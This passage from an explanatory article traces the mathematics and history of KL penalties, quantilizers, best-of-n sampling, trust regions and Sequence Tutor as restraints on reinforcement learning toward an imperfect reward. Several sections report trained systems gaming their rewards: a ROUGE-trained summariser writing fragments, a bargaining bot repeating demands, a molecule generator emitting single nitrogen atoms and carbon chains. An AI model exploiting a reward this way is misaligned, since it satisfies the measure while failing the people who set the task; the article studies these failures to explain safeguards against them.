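where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At order 1 this is the KL-penalised objective, with γ in place of β, and the post gives its exponential solution. At infinite order, according to the post, the solution is a quantilizer whose q depends on γ, ρ and the rewards. Finite orders above 1 interpolate between these solutions.

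The post states the results without proofs, but the proof for infinite order is short. All policies with the same largest density ratio M receive the same penalty, γ log M. By Taylor's earlier theorem, the quantilizer with q = 1/M has the highest expected reward among policies whose ratio never exceeds M. The best policy overall is therefore one of these quantilizers.

A penalty on the largest ratio changes the policy less gradually than a fixed limit does. In the three-response example, moving from imitation to always giving the rare response raises expected reward by 4.90 and adds a penalty of 6.91γ. The best policy is therefore to imitate ρ exactly if γ is above about 0.71, and to give the rare response every time if γ is below that. Narrowing the slice partway through a response never helps, because expected reward is linear in 1/q while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/q.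 A designer who wants a moderate quantilizer should therefore fix q directly.

Taylor saw the family as a way to train agents that interpolate between imitating people and maximising a score. The base distribution could be a learned model of human actions, and the agent could estimate its penalty from samples of its own outputs. At order 1, the estimate is the average log ratio in the sample, which is correct on average. At infinite order, it is the largest log ratio in the sample, which is too low whenever the sample misses a higher one. This makes the KL penalty easier to use with a language model, which has too many possible responses to enumerate.

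The post also describes a problem with finite orders. Suppose a person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku, but the system cannot do it the way the person does. A model trained to imitate the person will then usually fill in the grid wrongly, so a quantilizer with this model as its base distribution is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless the penalty is very weak. At a finite order the agent may succeed, but jessicata points out that it may do so by making some ways of filling in the grid much more likely than they were under the imitation model. There is then little assurance that it solves the puzzle in a human-like way.

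In a comment beneath the post, a reader considers order 0, which depends only on whether π gives an output any probability. Order 0 amounts to maximisation, because a policy could give the best output nearly all the probability, spread the rest over all other outputs and incur no penalty.

### Bounds on an unknown cost

Taylor showed that under a ratio limit, the expected value of any non-negative hidden cost c(y) is at most 1/q times its average under ρ.

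A KL limit also gives a bound, which follows from the formula for the best policy. The maximum of E[r] − β KL(π, ρ) is β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under ρ. That result holds for any function of the output, so put the cost in place of the reward and write λ for 1/β. Rearranging gives, for every policy π and every positive λ,

E_π[c] ≤ (1/λ) · (KL(π, ρ) + log E_ρ[exp(λc)]).

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Its last term depends on the exponential moment of the cost, the average of exp(λc) under ρ. Large costs dominate that average even when they are very rare, so knowing the ordinary average of the cost is not enough.

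If large costs are rare enough, the inequality is useful. Mroueh applies it to rewards that are sub-Gaussian under ρ, meaning that they stray from their average no more than a normal distribution allows. The same algebra works for costs. If σ is the standard deviation of that normal distribution, the expected cost can rise by at most

σ √(2 KL(π, ρ)).

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the rise is at most about 4.5σ, even if some of the policy's density ratios are very large. A limit on the density ratio also limits the KL divergence, so quantilizers have this guarantee too.

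The bound fails when the cost is heavy-tailed, meaning here that its exponential moment is infinite for every positive λ. Suppose that under ρ the cost exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so the average cost is 2. Suppose also that a policy follows ρ with probability 0.9964 and otherwise draws from the outputs whose cost exceeds a million. Those outputs have a probability of 10⁻¹² under ρ, so ρ restricted to them has a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from ρ. The policy's own divergence from ρ is at most 0.0036 × 27.6, or about 0.1 nats, because it makes these draws so rarely. But the average cost of those outputs is two million, so the policy's expected cost is about 7,200.

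Raising the threshold from a million to a billion and making the draws slightly rarer keeps the divergence at 0.1 nats but increases the expected cost to about 4.8 million. The expected cost has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues state more generally that for any heavy-tailed quantity and any positive KL limit, some policy within the limit has an arbitrarily large average. By contrast, a ratio limit of e^0.1, about 1.105, would keep the expected cost at or below 2.21.

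A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so every exponential moment is finite. But an exponential moment can still be far too large for the bound to be useful, and designers cannot reliably estimate it by sampling. Ten thousand draws from ρ have only a 1 per cent chance of including a one-in-a-million output.

Such an output shows how much more a KL limit allows. The table gives the highest probability that a policy can assign to it under limits on different orders of divergence:

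| Limit | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Infinite order (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.0013 | 0.0000027 |
| 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.022 |

If an output has probability one in a million under ρ, ratio limits of e and e¹⁰ cap its new probability at about 2.7 in a million and 2.2%, respectively. To calculate the KL divergence, we give the output probability p and divide the rest among the other outputs in proportion to ρ. At p = 0.76, the output's log ratio is about 13.5 nats, which contributes about 10.3 nats to the average. The other outputs become less likely and subtract about 0.3, so the KL divergence is about 10 nats. A KL limit of 1 nat allows the output a probability of nearly one in ten.

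Finite orders above 1 have intermediate guarantees, which somewhat softens Taylor's criticism of them. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[c] ≤ √(exp(D₂(π, ρ)) · E_ρ[c²]),

so the designer needs the average of the squared cost. More generally, order α needs the average of c raised to the power α/(α − 1). In the example with the 1/t² tail, the squared cost has an infinite average and order 2 guarantees nothing. Order 3 needs only the average of c^1.5, which is 4. As the order goes to infinity the power falls to 1, and the ordinary average is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), for some positive θ. Any fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 then puts a finite limit on how far the average reward can rise.

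The failure of the KL bound concerns the worst policy within a KL limit, and the optimum of the penalised reward is a particular policy. Its density ratios are exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the average reward under ρ. If rewards never exceed r_max, no ratio exceeds

exp((r_max − r̄)/β).

In the three-response example at β = 1, this gives 134, and the actual maximum is 113. A bounded reward therefore gives the exact KL optimum a quantilizer-style guarantee, but the guarantee weakens very quickly as β falls. With the same rewards and β = 0.05, the factor is about e⁹⁸. The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy that training has brought only near the optimum.

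### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy ρ, connects the two approaches. A response y can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which happens with probability at most nρ(y). The density ratio between best-of-n and ρ therefore never exceeds n, and the expected hidden cost is at most n times its average under ρ. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same limit on the density ratio to show that the rate at which the reward model picks the wrong winner in a comparison grows at most n-fold under best-of-n.

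Best-of-n is not quite a quantilizer, because its outputs have no sharp cut-off. Rank the reference policy's responses by reward and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If there are so many responses that percentiles are effectively continuous, the highest of n draws has the density ratio

n u^(n−1).

The ratio reaches n only at the top of the ranking. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 never chooses a response below the top 1/64, but about 36 per cent of best-of-64 outputs come from there. The average percentile is 98.5 for best-of-64 and 99.2 for the quantilizer, although both have the same largest ratio.

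Best-of-n is also the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective with reward log u and KL coefficient 1/(n − 1), because its density ratio, n u^(n−1), equals n exp((n − 1) log u). Since u is a percentile, log u cannot exceed zero however high the reward model's score is, so the density ratio cannot exceed n.

The KL divergence is the average log ratio,

E[log n + (n − 1) log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

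because log u averages −1/n over the outputs of best-of-n. With n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats. The quantilizer with q = 1/64 has a divergence of 4.16 nats. Mroueh also derives a formula for other orders, which gives best-of-64 a divergence of 3.47 nats at order 2 and approaches 4.16 as the order goes to infinity.

Researchers had often treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, rather than its exact value, when there are finitely many responses with distinct rewards. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula grows without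 limit and gives 3.17 nats at n = 64.

The formula overstates the divergence when several of the n draws are likely to be the same response. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. For n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about one in a million. Long answers may well meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers do not. In the three-response example, best-of-5 gives the rare response a probability of 0.005, and the divergence is 0.33 nats rather than the formula's 0.81.

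Mroueh extends the upper bound to infinite sets of responses and to rewards that may give different responses the same score, under a technical condition on how responses depend on their scores. The formula is exact if every response has a different reward and the rewards under ρ have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. A model with finitely many possible responses can only approximate these conditions.

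In the experiments in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), best-of-n also earned nearly as much reward as is theoretically possible for its KL divergence. The paper derives the highest reward gain over the reference policy at each value of β, which equals β times the sum of the KL divergences from π to ρ and from ρ to π. In the three-response example at β = 1, the divergences are 0.49 and 0.17, so the expected reward rises by 0.66.

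A developer can therefore get close to the KL optimum while keeping a ratio limit, but the number of draws restricts how far the policy can move from the reference. Beirami and colleagues find very good trade-offs between divergence and how often outputs beat the reference policy's with n below 1,000, which corresponds to at most 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws for every answer. Reinforcement learning can move a policy that far without so many draws, but a KL penalty alone does not preserve the ratio limit.

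## Where did penalties for leaving a reference policy come from?

Control theorists were adding a KL divergence to a controller's costs by 2006, nine years before Taylor proposed quantilization. Over the next decade, reinforcement learning researchers used the same term, for different reasons, to keep a policy near the natural behaviour of a physical system, a uniform choice among actions, or the policy from the previous training update.

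### KL control

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest total cost. The standard model is a Markov decision problem. In each state the controller picks an action and incurs a cost, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. In the Bellman equation, v(s) equals the cost of the current step plus the expected v of the next state, minimised over actions. The minimisation makes the equation hard to solve, because an algorithm has to search through the actions in every state and repeat the search as its estimates of v improve.

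Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, a conference paper from 2006, found a class of problems that need no such search. The controller chooses the transition probabilities π(s'|s) directly. The reference distribution ρ(s'|s) describes how the system moves when nobody controls it. Each step costs c(s) for being in state s, plus KL(π, ρ) for changing the system's behaviour:

v(s) = min over π of [c(s) + KL(π, ρ) + Σ π(s'|s) v(s')].

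The last two terms are the penalised objective from RLHF with the sign reversed, where the reward is −v(s') and the KL coefficient is 1. The best value of that objective is log Z, so the minimum here is −log Z:

v(s) = c(s) − log Σ ρ(s'|s) exp(−v(s')).

Now define z(s) = exp(−v(s)) and take exponentials of both sides:

z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σ ρ(s'|s) z(s').

The equation no longer contains a minimisation and is linear in z, so a problem with n states becomes n linear equations. The optimal controller moves from state s to each next state s' with probability proportional to ρ(s'|s) z(s').

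Suppose a corridor has a goal at one end, a near square beside it and a far square beyond that. Each step away from the goal costs 1. An uncontrolled walker on the near square goes either way with equal probability, and on the far square always goes back to the near one. With z = 1 at the goal, the equations are

z(near) = e⁻¹ (½ + ½ z(far)) and z(far) = e⁻¹ z(near).

The solution is z(near) = 0.197 and z(far) = 0.073, which correspond to costs of 1.62 and 2.62. The optimal controller steps from the near square to the goal 93 per cent of the time.

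Without the KL term, the costs would be exactly 1 and 2, the number of steps to the goal. Todorov showed how to recover such path lengths by raising the cost of each step until the KL term hardly matters. At a cost of 40 per step, the near square's total is 40.69, which gives 1.02 after division by 40. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) applied this method to a map of 190,914 internet routers, using the penalty purely as a computational device. Rounding down gave every path length correctly, about five times faster than dynamic programming, the usual method.

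Elsewhere the penalty represents effort. In one of Todorov's examples, a controller incurs a loss of 1 whenever a fair coin lands heads. It can bias the coin, but doing so adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin. The expected total is lowest, at 0.38, when the coin lands heads 27 per cent of the time. It is 0.50 if the coin stays fair and 0.69 if it always lands tails. For many continuous systems with random noise, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the control signal, a standard measure of energy.

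Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the divergence to whole trajectories. The optimal distribution over trajectories is then

π(trajectory) = ρ(trajectory) exp(−total cost) / Z.

This is the optimal RLHF policy at β = 1, with a trajectory in place of a response and the negative cost in place of the reward. It has the form of Bayes' rule, so finding the best next move becomes a problem of probabilistic inference. Statisticians already had approximate algorithms for such problems, and Kappen and colleagues tested these algorithms on a block-stacking task. An exact calculation for four blocks and six positions over 11 steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, while an approximate method could handle 40 blocks and eight positions over 80 steps.

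The reference distribution for the blocks consisted of random legal moves. It couldn't be relied on to build a tower, but KL control doesn't require that. The reference only has to describe what the system can do and what it does by default, whereas a quantilizer's base distribution must be safe to sample from. Both methods exclude anything with zero probability under the reference. Todorov valued this because it stops the controller from making physically impossible jumps to the goal.

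Control theorists also used Rényi divergences before Taylor's 2016 post. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2011) extends Todorov's problems from the KL divergence to the whole Rényi family and interprets the result as risk-sensitive control. When the family's parameter is positive, the controller avoids risk from chance events in the system, and larger values make it more cautious.

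### Entropy bonuses and noisy estimates

A second group of methods uses a uniform reference, which makes the KL penalty an entropy bonus apart from a constant. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as KL control with a flat prior. That method, from 2008, infers the reward people are pursuing from their behaviour. It assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward, which allows for people who don't always choose the best one.

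Soft Q-learning uses the same idea to train an agent. Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s,a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state. *Soft* Q-learning replaces that maximum with

β log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/β),

where the sum runs over the next actions a'. If β is 1 and two actions are worth 1 and 0, this soft maximum is 1.31. If they are worth 10 and 0, it is 10.00005. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) makes the general point that the soft update comes to resemble the ordinary one as rewards grow.

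Researchers usually add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. An agent that settles early on the action that looks best never finds out whether another is better, and the bonus keeps it trying alternatives.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, used the penalty for a different reason, to counter overestimation in Q-learning. Q-learning picks the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate then averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest averages 0.998. Q-learning uses these inflated values to update its estimates for earlier states, so the error spreads.

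G-learning, Fox and colleagues' method, penalises KL divergence from a fixed prior policy. At β = 1 with a uniform prior, the value in the two-action example averages 0.22 instead of 0.5. A very strong penalty would bring it to 0, which is correct here, but a strong penalty usually makes estimates too low because it averages good actions with bad ones. Fox and colleagues therefore start with a strong penalty and weaken it as data accumulate. They tested G-learning in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal despite random slips and noisy costs. With noisy costs, G-learning learned more accurate values and better policies than Q-learning and the other methods tested.

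They used a uniform prior throughout, but they also discuss informative priors, such as one that makes walking into a wall unlikely. They advise including everything the designer knows in the prior and nothing more. An informative prior is closer to a language model used as a reference policy, although its purpose is still to speed up learning.

The winner's curse closely resembles overoptimisation, since in both cases an optimiser exploits errors in its own estimates. But repeated experience averages out random noise, so G-learning can safely reduce its penalty to zero over time. A reward model that consistently overrates some kind of nonsense will keep overrating it however often the policy tries it, so weakening the penalty over time would expose the policy to the error.

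### Trust regions

A third group of methods limits how far one training update may move the policy from its previous version. This limit is called a trust region because the algorithm's estimates can be trusted only near the policy that produced the data.

In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) maximise expected reward subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the observed distribution of states and actions. The observations may come from the previous policy or another agent. Peters and colleagues wanted to prevent updates that lose useful experience. For example, if an agent has tried only bad actions in some state, a policy chosen purely for its returns will avoid that state, even if an untried action there is excellent. The limit did not always stop policies from settling too early. In a simulated table-tennis task where a robot learned to select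 its strokes, a policy that began with a success rate of about 24 per cent could get stuck at about 39 per cent, while better starting policies reached up to 59 per cent.

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, used probabilistic inference to derive a method that updates the reference policy at each step. It treats the current policy as a prior, finds the best KL-penalised policy relative to it, and uses the result as the next prior. They prove that expected cost falls whenever the policy changes, and they derive their reinforcement learning algorithm, Ψ-learning, from this method. Each step has an exact solution even though the original control problem generally does not, so the method combines tractability with gradual improvement.

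Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted reliable updates for neural networks. Their algorithm, TRPO, collects experience with the current policy and uses it to estimate how well a modified policy would do. The estimate pretends that the new policy would visit the same states as the old one, which is nearly true only for small changes. Schulman and colleagues prove that the new policy's true expected reward is at least the estimate minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where

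C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward, and ε is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average in the same state. An algorithm that maximises this lower bound can never make the policy worse. But if γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, C is 39,600, and a penalty that large permits only tiny steps. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence across states. This divergence, KL(old, new), averages over the old policy's actions, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the new policy's.

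PPO, the algorithm that most RLHF developers adopted, is a simpler successor. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One *clips* the objective, so that the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than, say, 1.2 times as likely as it was under the previous policy, or a bad action less than 0.8 times as likely. The other subtracts a KL penalty and adjusts its coefficient after each update. The coefficient doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5.

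They compared the versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With no limit on updates, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot performing far worse than a random policy. So the main benefit came from having some limit on each update.

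Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that clipping changes the policy exactly as a KL penalty would if its coefficient varied from sample to sample and jumped at the clipping boundary. In their tests on five simulated control tasks, clipping and this penalty had indistinguishable learning curves.

Clipping also resembles a quantilizer's cap, since both use the density ratio. A cap of 1.2 corresponds to q = 0.83. But clipping only removes the incentive to exceed the cap, and PPO measures the ratio relative to a policy that it replaces after every update. Even if no update exceeded a ratio of 1.2, an action with a probability of one in a thousand could become certain after 38 updates.

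### How small steps add up

A KL penalty relative to the previous policy allows the same kind of drift. For a single decision with known rewards, each round of Rawlik and colleagues' procedure multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β) and rescales it. After k rounds, the policy is

π_k(y) = ρ(y) exp(k r(y)/β) / Z_k,

where ρ is the original policy and Z_k makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is also the optimum for a fixed reference with the coefficient β/k. The penalty relative to the original policy gets weaker with every update, although β never changes.

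We can use the earlier example of three responses, in which the rare one has the highest reward, to compare a reference that moves after each update with one that stays fixed. In both cases β is 20, a very strong penalty.

| Updates | Rare response, moving reference | KL from original (nats) | Rare response, fixed reference | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
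| 10 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.113 | 0.49 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 |
| 40 | 0.931 | 6.21 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 |
| 80 | 1.000 | 6.91 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 |

No single update with the moving reference has a divergence above about 0.007 nats, which is within the range of 0.003 to 0.03 that Schulman and colleagues tried as targets for PPO. The first 40 divergences add up to 0.11 nats, yet the policy ends up 6.21 nats from where it started. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the sum of the steps is not an upper limit on the total. With a fixed reference, the policy reaches its optimum in one exact update and stays there.

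Trust regions alone therefore don't determine how far the policy ends up from where it started. A developer who relies on them has to stop training early, so the number of updates limits drift, as the KL coefficient otherwise would. The designers of TRPO and PPO had no reason to limit drift, because they wanted robots to improve as much as possible from nearly random behaviour.

RLHF developers who train with PPO normally use both restraints. PPO limits each update for stability, and the penalty in the reward limits the total distance from the reference policy. The formulas are easy to confuse. For example, *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives a common PPO-style objective as expected advantage minus β times a KL divergence. This looks like the RLHF penalty, but it compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest data instead of with the reference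 policy.

### A fixed reference at OpenAI in 2017

The penalty with a fixed reference appeared in work from OpenAI in April 2017, about two years before Ziegler and colleagues applied it to human preferences. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, maximise

E[r] − τ KL(π, ρ),

and they call ρ a "reference" policy. The coefficient τ plays the part of β, and they derive the same optimum as in RLHF. John Schulman, who also led the work on TRPO and PPO, was then at OpenAI, and the two co-authors were affiliated with both OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley.

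For tasks with many steps, Schulman and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward at every step and train the agent to account for future penalties. Many earlier algorithms used only the penalty at the current step. They suggest thinking of the KL terms as a penalty for "mental effort", which an agent may accept now to save effort later. Token-by-token penalties in RLHF have the same structure, since an early token can lead to a continuation that is likely or unlikely under the reference policy.

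The paper's main purpose was theoretical. It proves that, with a KL penalty, policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, can make updates equivalent to those of Q-learning. The general formula allows any reference policy, but the Atari experiments used a uniform one, which makes the penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus. Counting future penalties worked as well as the usual method, or possibly better.

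The constant that separates the KL penalty from the entropy bonus does not change the ranking of actions within a single step, but adding a positive constant to every step's reward encourages longer games. When Schulman and colleagues tested soft Q-learning, the entropy bonus did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning and the KL penalty did worse. They suspected that the gain came from the constant.

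OpenAI researchers therefore had the formula, its exact solution and a way to train with it before RLHF was applied to language models. But the 2017 paper does not discuss rewards that misstate what the designer wants, and that concern did not motivate the earlier methods either. Fox and colleagues worried about noisy estimates of a correct reward, and Peters and colleagues about too few samples and errors in the model of the environment. Distrust of the reward itself became a motive in *Sequence Tutor*. Jaques and colleagues used a trained sequence model as the fixed reference and warned that handwritten rewards often "cannot be fully trusted".

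## How did the penalty reach models that generate sequences?

In the mid-2010s, researchers who used reinforcement learning to train text generators found that it could raise a model's score while making its language worse. Most responded by mixing in more training on human examples. Natasha Jaques and colleagues instead kept a frozen copy of the trained model as a reference policy and penalised KL divergence from it. They applied this method first to melodies, in a paper posted in November 2016, later to molecules, and in 2019 to dialogue.

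### Training on a score

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes two problems with generating text from a network that has only learned to predict the next word. First, the network always continues human text during training but has to continue its own text in use, so early mistakes lead to later ones. Second, researchers judge its output by a measure that played no part in training. For translations this is usually BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human translation. ROUGE is a similar measure for summaries. Reinforcement learning can train the network on either measure, even though neither is differentiable, because it needs only the score.

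An untrained network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words almost never writes anything that scores well, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge from a random start. Their method, MIXER, starts from a trained network and at first applies reinforcement learning only to the last two or three words of each sentence, while the supervised loss covers the rest. It then extends reinforcement learning in steps to the whole sentence. MIXER beat supervised training on all three tasks tested, though *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER is very sensitive to the schedule for these steps.

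MIXER used a supervised loss to make learning possible, but by the end of training nothing kept the network's output close to human text. One result suggests that this had a drawback. When Ranzato and colleagues trained a summariser on ROUGE, its ROUGE score rose from 13.0 to 16.2, but its BLEU score was 5.8, compared with the supervised network's 8.2.

Other teams kept the supervised loss throughout. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) added it to the reinforcement learning objective with a small weight to stabilise training. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of the combined English–French models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters gave the translations 4.44 out of 6, compared with 4.46 before. The sample of 500 sentences may have been too small to show such a slight gain, or the higher BLEU score may not have reflected what readers value. Google's team left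 reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compared several weights for the supervised loss and found that 0.3 gave the best translations.

The damage is plainest in summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one network on ROUGE alone and another on a mixture of ROUGE and the supervised loss. Five people then rated the summaries of each of 100 news articles from 1 to 10:

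| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the best ROUGE score produced the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about a motor race began well but ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps", yet it scored higher than the other two networks' summaries of the same article.

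A reward earned against a simulated partner can be as poor a measure of quality as a word count. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. They made one supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates, and they froze the partner bot because training both bots made their language diverge from human language. The bot trained with reinforcement learning averaged 7.1 points to its frozen partner's 4.2, but against people it averaged 4.3, less than the supervised bot's 4.7. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

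The remedy closest to the KL penalty came from Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. Their chatbot reward favoured replies that add information and are hard to answer with "I don't know". To stop the bot from earning reward with ungrammatical replies, they added a coherence term that included each reply's log-probability under the original trained model. This gave their reward the likelihood term of a KL penalty, but not the entropy term. They conceded that a handwritten reward "can't possibly cover" everything crucial to a good conversation.

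### Why a supervised loss is a weaker restraint

Mixing in the supervised loss also keeps a model near human text, but it measures the distance in the opposite direction from the KL penalty, averaging over what people wrote rather than what the model writes. If a model produced nonsense 80 per cent of the time and ordinary human text otherwise, its supervised loss would rise by only log 5, or 1.6 nats, on each human example, however absurd the nonsense was.

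The earlier example of three responses makes the difference concrete. Suppose human text follows ρ exactly, and the policy maximises expected reward plus λ times the average of log π over human text. At the optimum,

π(y) = λρ(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where the constant μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 1, the rare response, which has a reward of 5, gets a probability of about 0.80. A KL penalty with β = 1 allows it 0.11. Now suppose the rare response is nonsense that people write one time in a million instead of one in a thousand. The supervised loss still allows it about 0.80, while the KL penalty cuts it to about one in 8,000.

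A larger λ would suppress the nonsense, but the λ required rises with the reward the nonsense earns. Real networks are more constrained than this calculation assumes, because a change that produces nonsense usually also makes human text less likely. That may be why the mixed loss worked well for Paulus and colleagues.

### Sequence Tutor

Jaques and colleagues developed Sequence Tutor at Google Brain and several universities. They objected that earlier methods used supervised training mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then overwrote the original policy. Overwriting it does little harm if the reward captures the whole task, but they wanted a method for rewards that capture only part of it.

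They start with a recurrent network trained on data and make three copies. Two of these learn to estimate future reward, as in ordinary deep Q-learning. The third, which they call the Reward RNN, never changes. It supplies the probability that the original network would have given to each token. Over whole sequences, the objective is to maximise

E[r]/c − KL(π, ρ),

where ρ is the frozen network. Multiplying by c gives the objective later used in RLHF, with c as the KL coefficient β.

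They compared three ways to train towards it:

- *Q-learning with a log prior* adds log ρ(a|s) to the reward for choosing token a after the sequence s. It leaves out the entropy term, so its best policy always makes the same choice. To get varied output, Jaques and colleagues sampled from a softmax of the learned values after training.
- *Ψ-learning* includes the entropy term by replacing the maximum over next tokens with a soft maximum. Its target for Ψ(s,a) is r/c + log ρ(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s',a'), where γ discounts the future, and the policy is proportional to exp Ψ.
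- *G-learning* stores only the correction to the frozen network, so that the policy is proportional to ρ exp G.

Since Ψ equals log ρ + G, the last two have the same ideal solution and can differ only in how well a network learns it.

Jaques and colleagues credit the framework to work on KL control by Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik, and they took the names of the last two algorithms from Rawlik's and Fox's papers. Rawlik's method replaces the reference policy at every step, and Fox's experiments used a uniform one. Sequence Tutor instead uses a network that already contains most of what the designers want to keep.

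### Melodies

The first test used a small network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs. It predicted the next note well, but its own tunes wandered, and 63.3 per cent of its notes were part of excessive repetitions of a single note. Jaques and colleagues wrote rewards for following rules based on a textbook of melodic composition, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating motifs. They subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note. They described these rules as an incomplete measure of success, meant to guide the network rather than define good music.

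The table gives some of the results from 100,000 melodies per network, with c = 0.5:

| | Original network | Q with log prior | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

They also trained a network on the rules alone. The frozen network gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what it would give to notes picked at random from the 38 available actions. All three versions of Sequence Tutor stayed closer to the frozen network. G-learning stayed closest and followed the rules least well.

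Listeners recruited online then gave 192 ratings comparing pairs of melodies. They significantly preferred all three tuned networks to the original, and preferred the Q and Ψ versions to the G version. This is good evidence that the rules improved the music, but weaker evidence that the penalty did, because the listeners did not hear the network trained on rules alone. They also did not distinguish between the Ψ version and the Q version, which has no entropy term.

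### Molecules

The second test, which involved generating molecules, shows more of what can go wrong with a reward. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, in which C stands for a carbon atom and N for a nitrogen atom. Only 30.3 per cent of the strings from the original network described valid molecules. The reward combined validity with ease of synthesis, resemblance to known drugs and logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water.

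The network found ways to exploit this reward. It repeatedly generated the single letter N, which is a valid molecule, or long chains of carbon, which have an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues added penalties by hand for any string that was shorter than every training example or had a longer run of carbon atoms than any of them. With these penalties and c = 2.85, validity rose to 35.8 per cent and average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21. The drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the network still tended to generate simple molecules made mostly of carbon.

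They explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and that the original network produces carbon very often. A KL penalty discourages unusual output, so it does little to prevent an exploit that relies on short strings of common characters.

Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took up the idea at the drug company AstraZeneca and cited Sequence Tutor for it. They wanted to avoid both the handwritten patches and the overly simple molecules. Their network, which they describe as "anchored to the prior policy", learns to match a target log-probability,

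log ρ(y) + σ S(y),

where S is the score and σ its weight. Training minimises the squared gap between this target and the network's own log-probability for strings that the network has just generated. With those strings held fixed, the average update points in the same direction as one for a KL-penalised reward with β = 1/σ.

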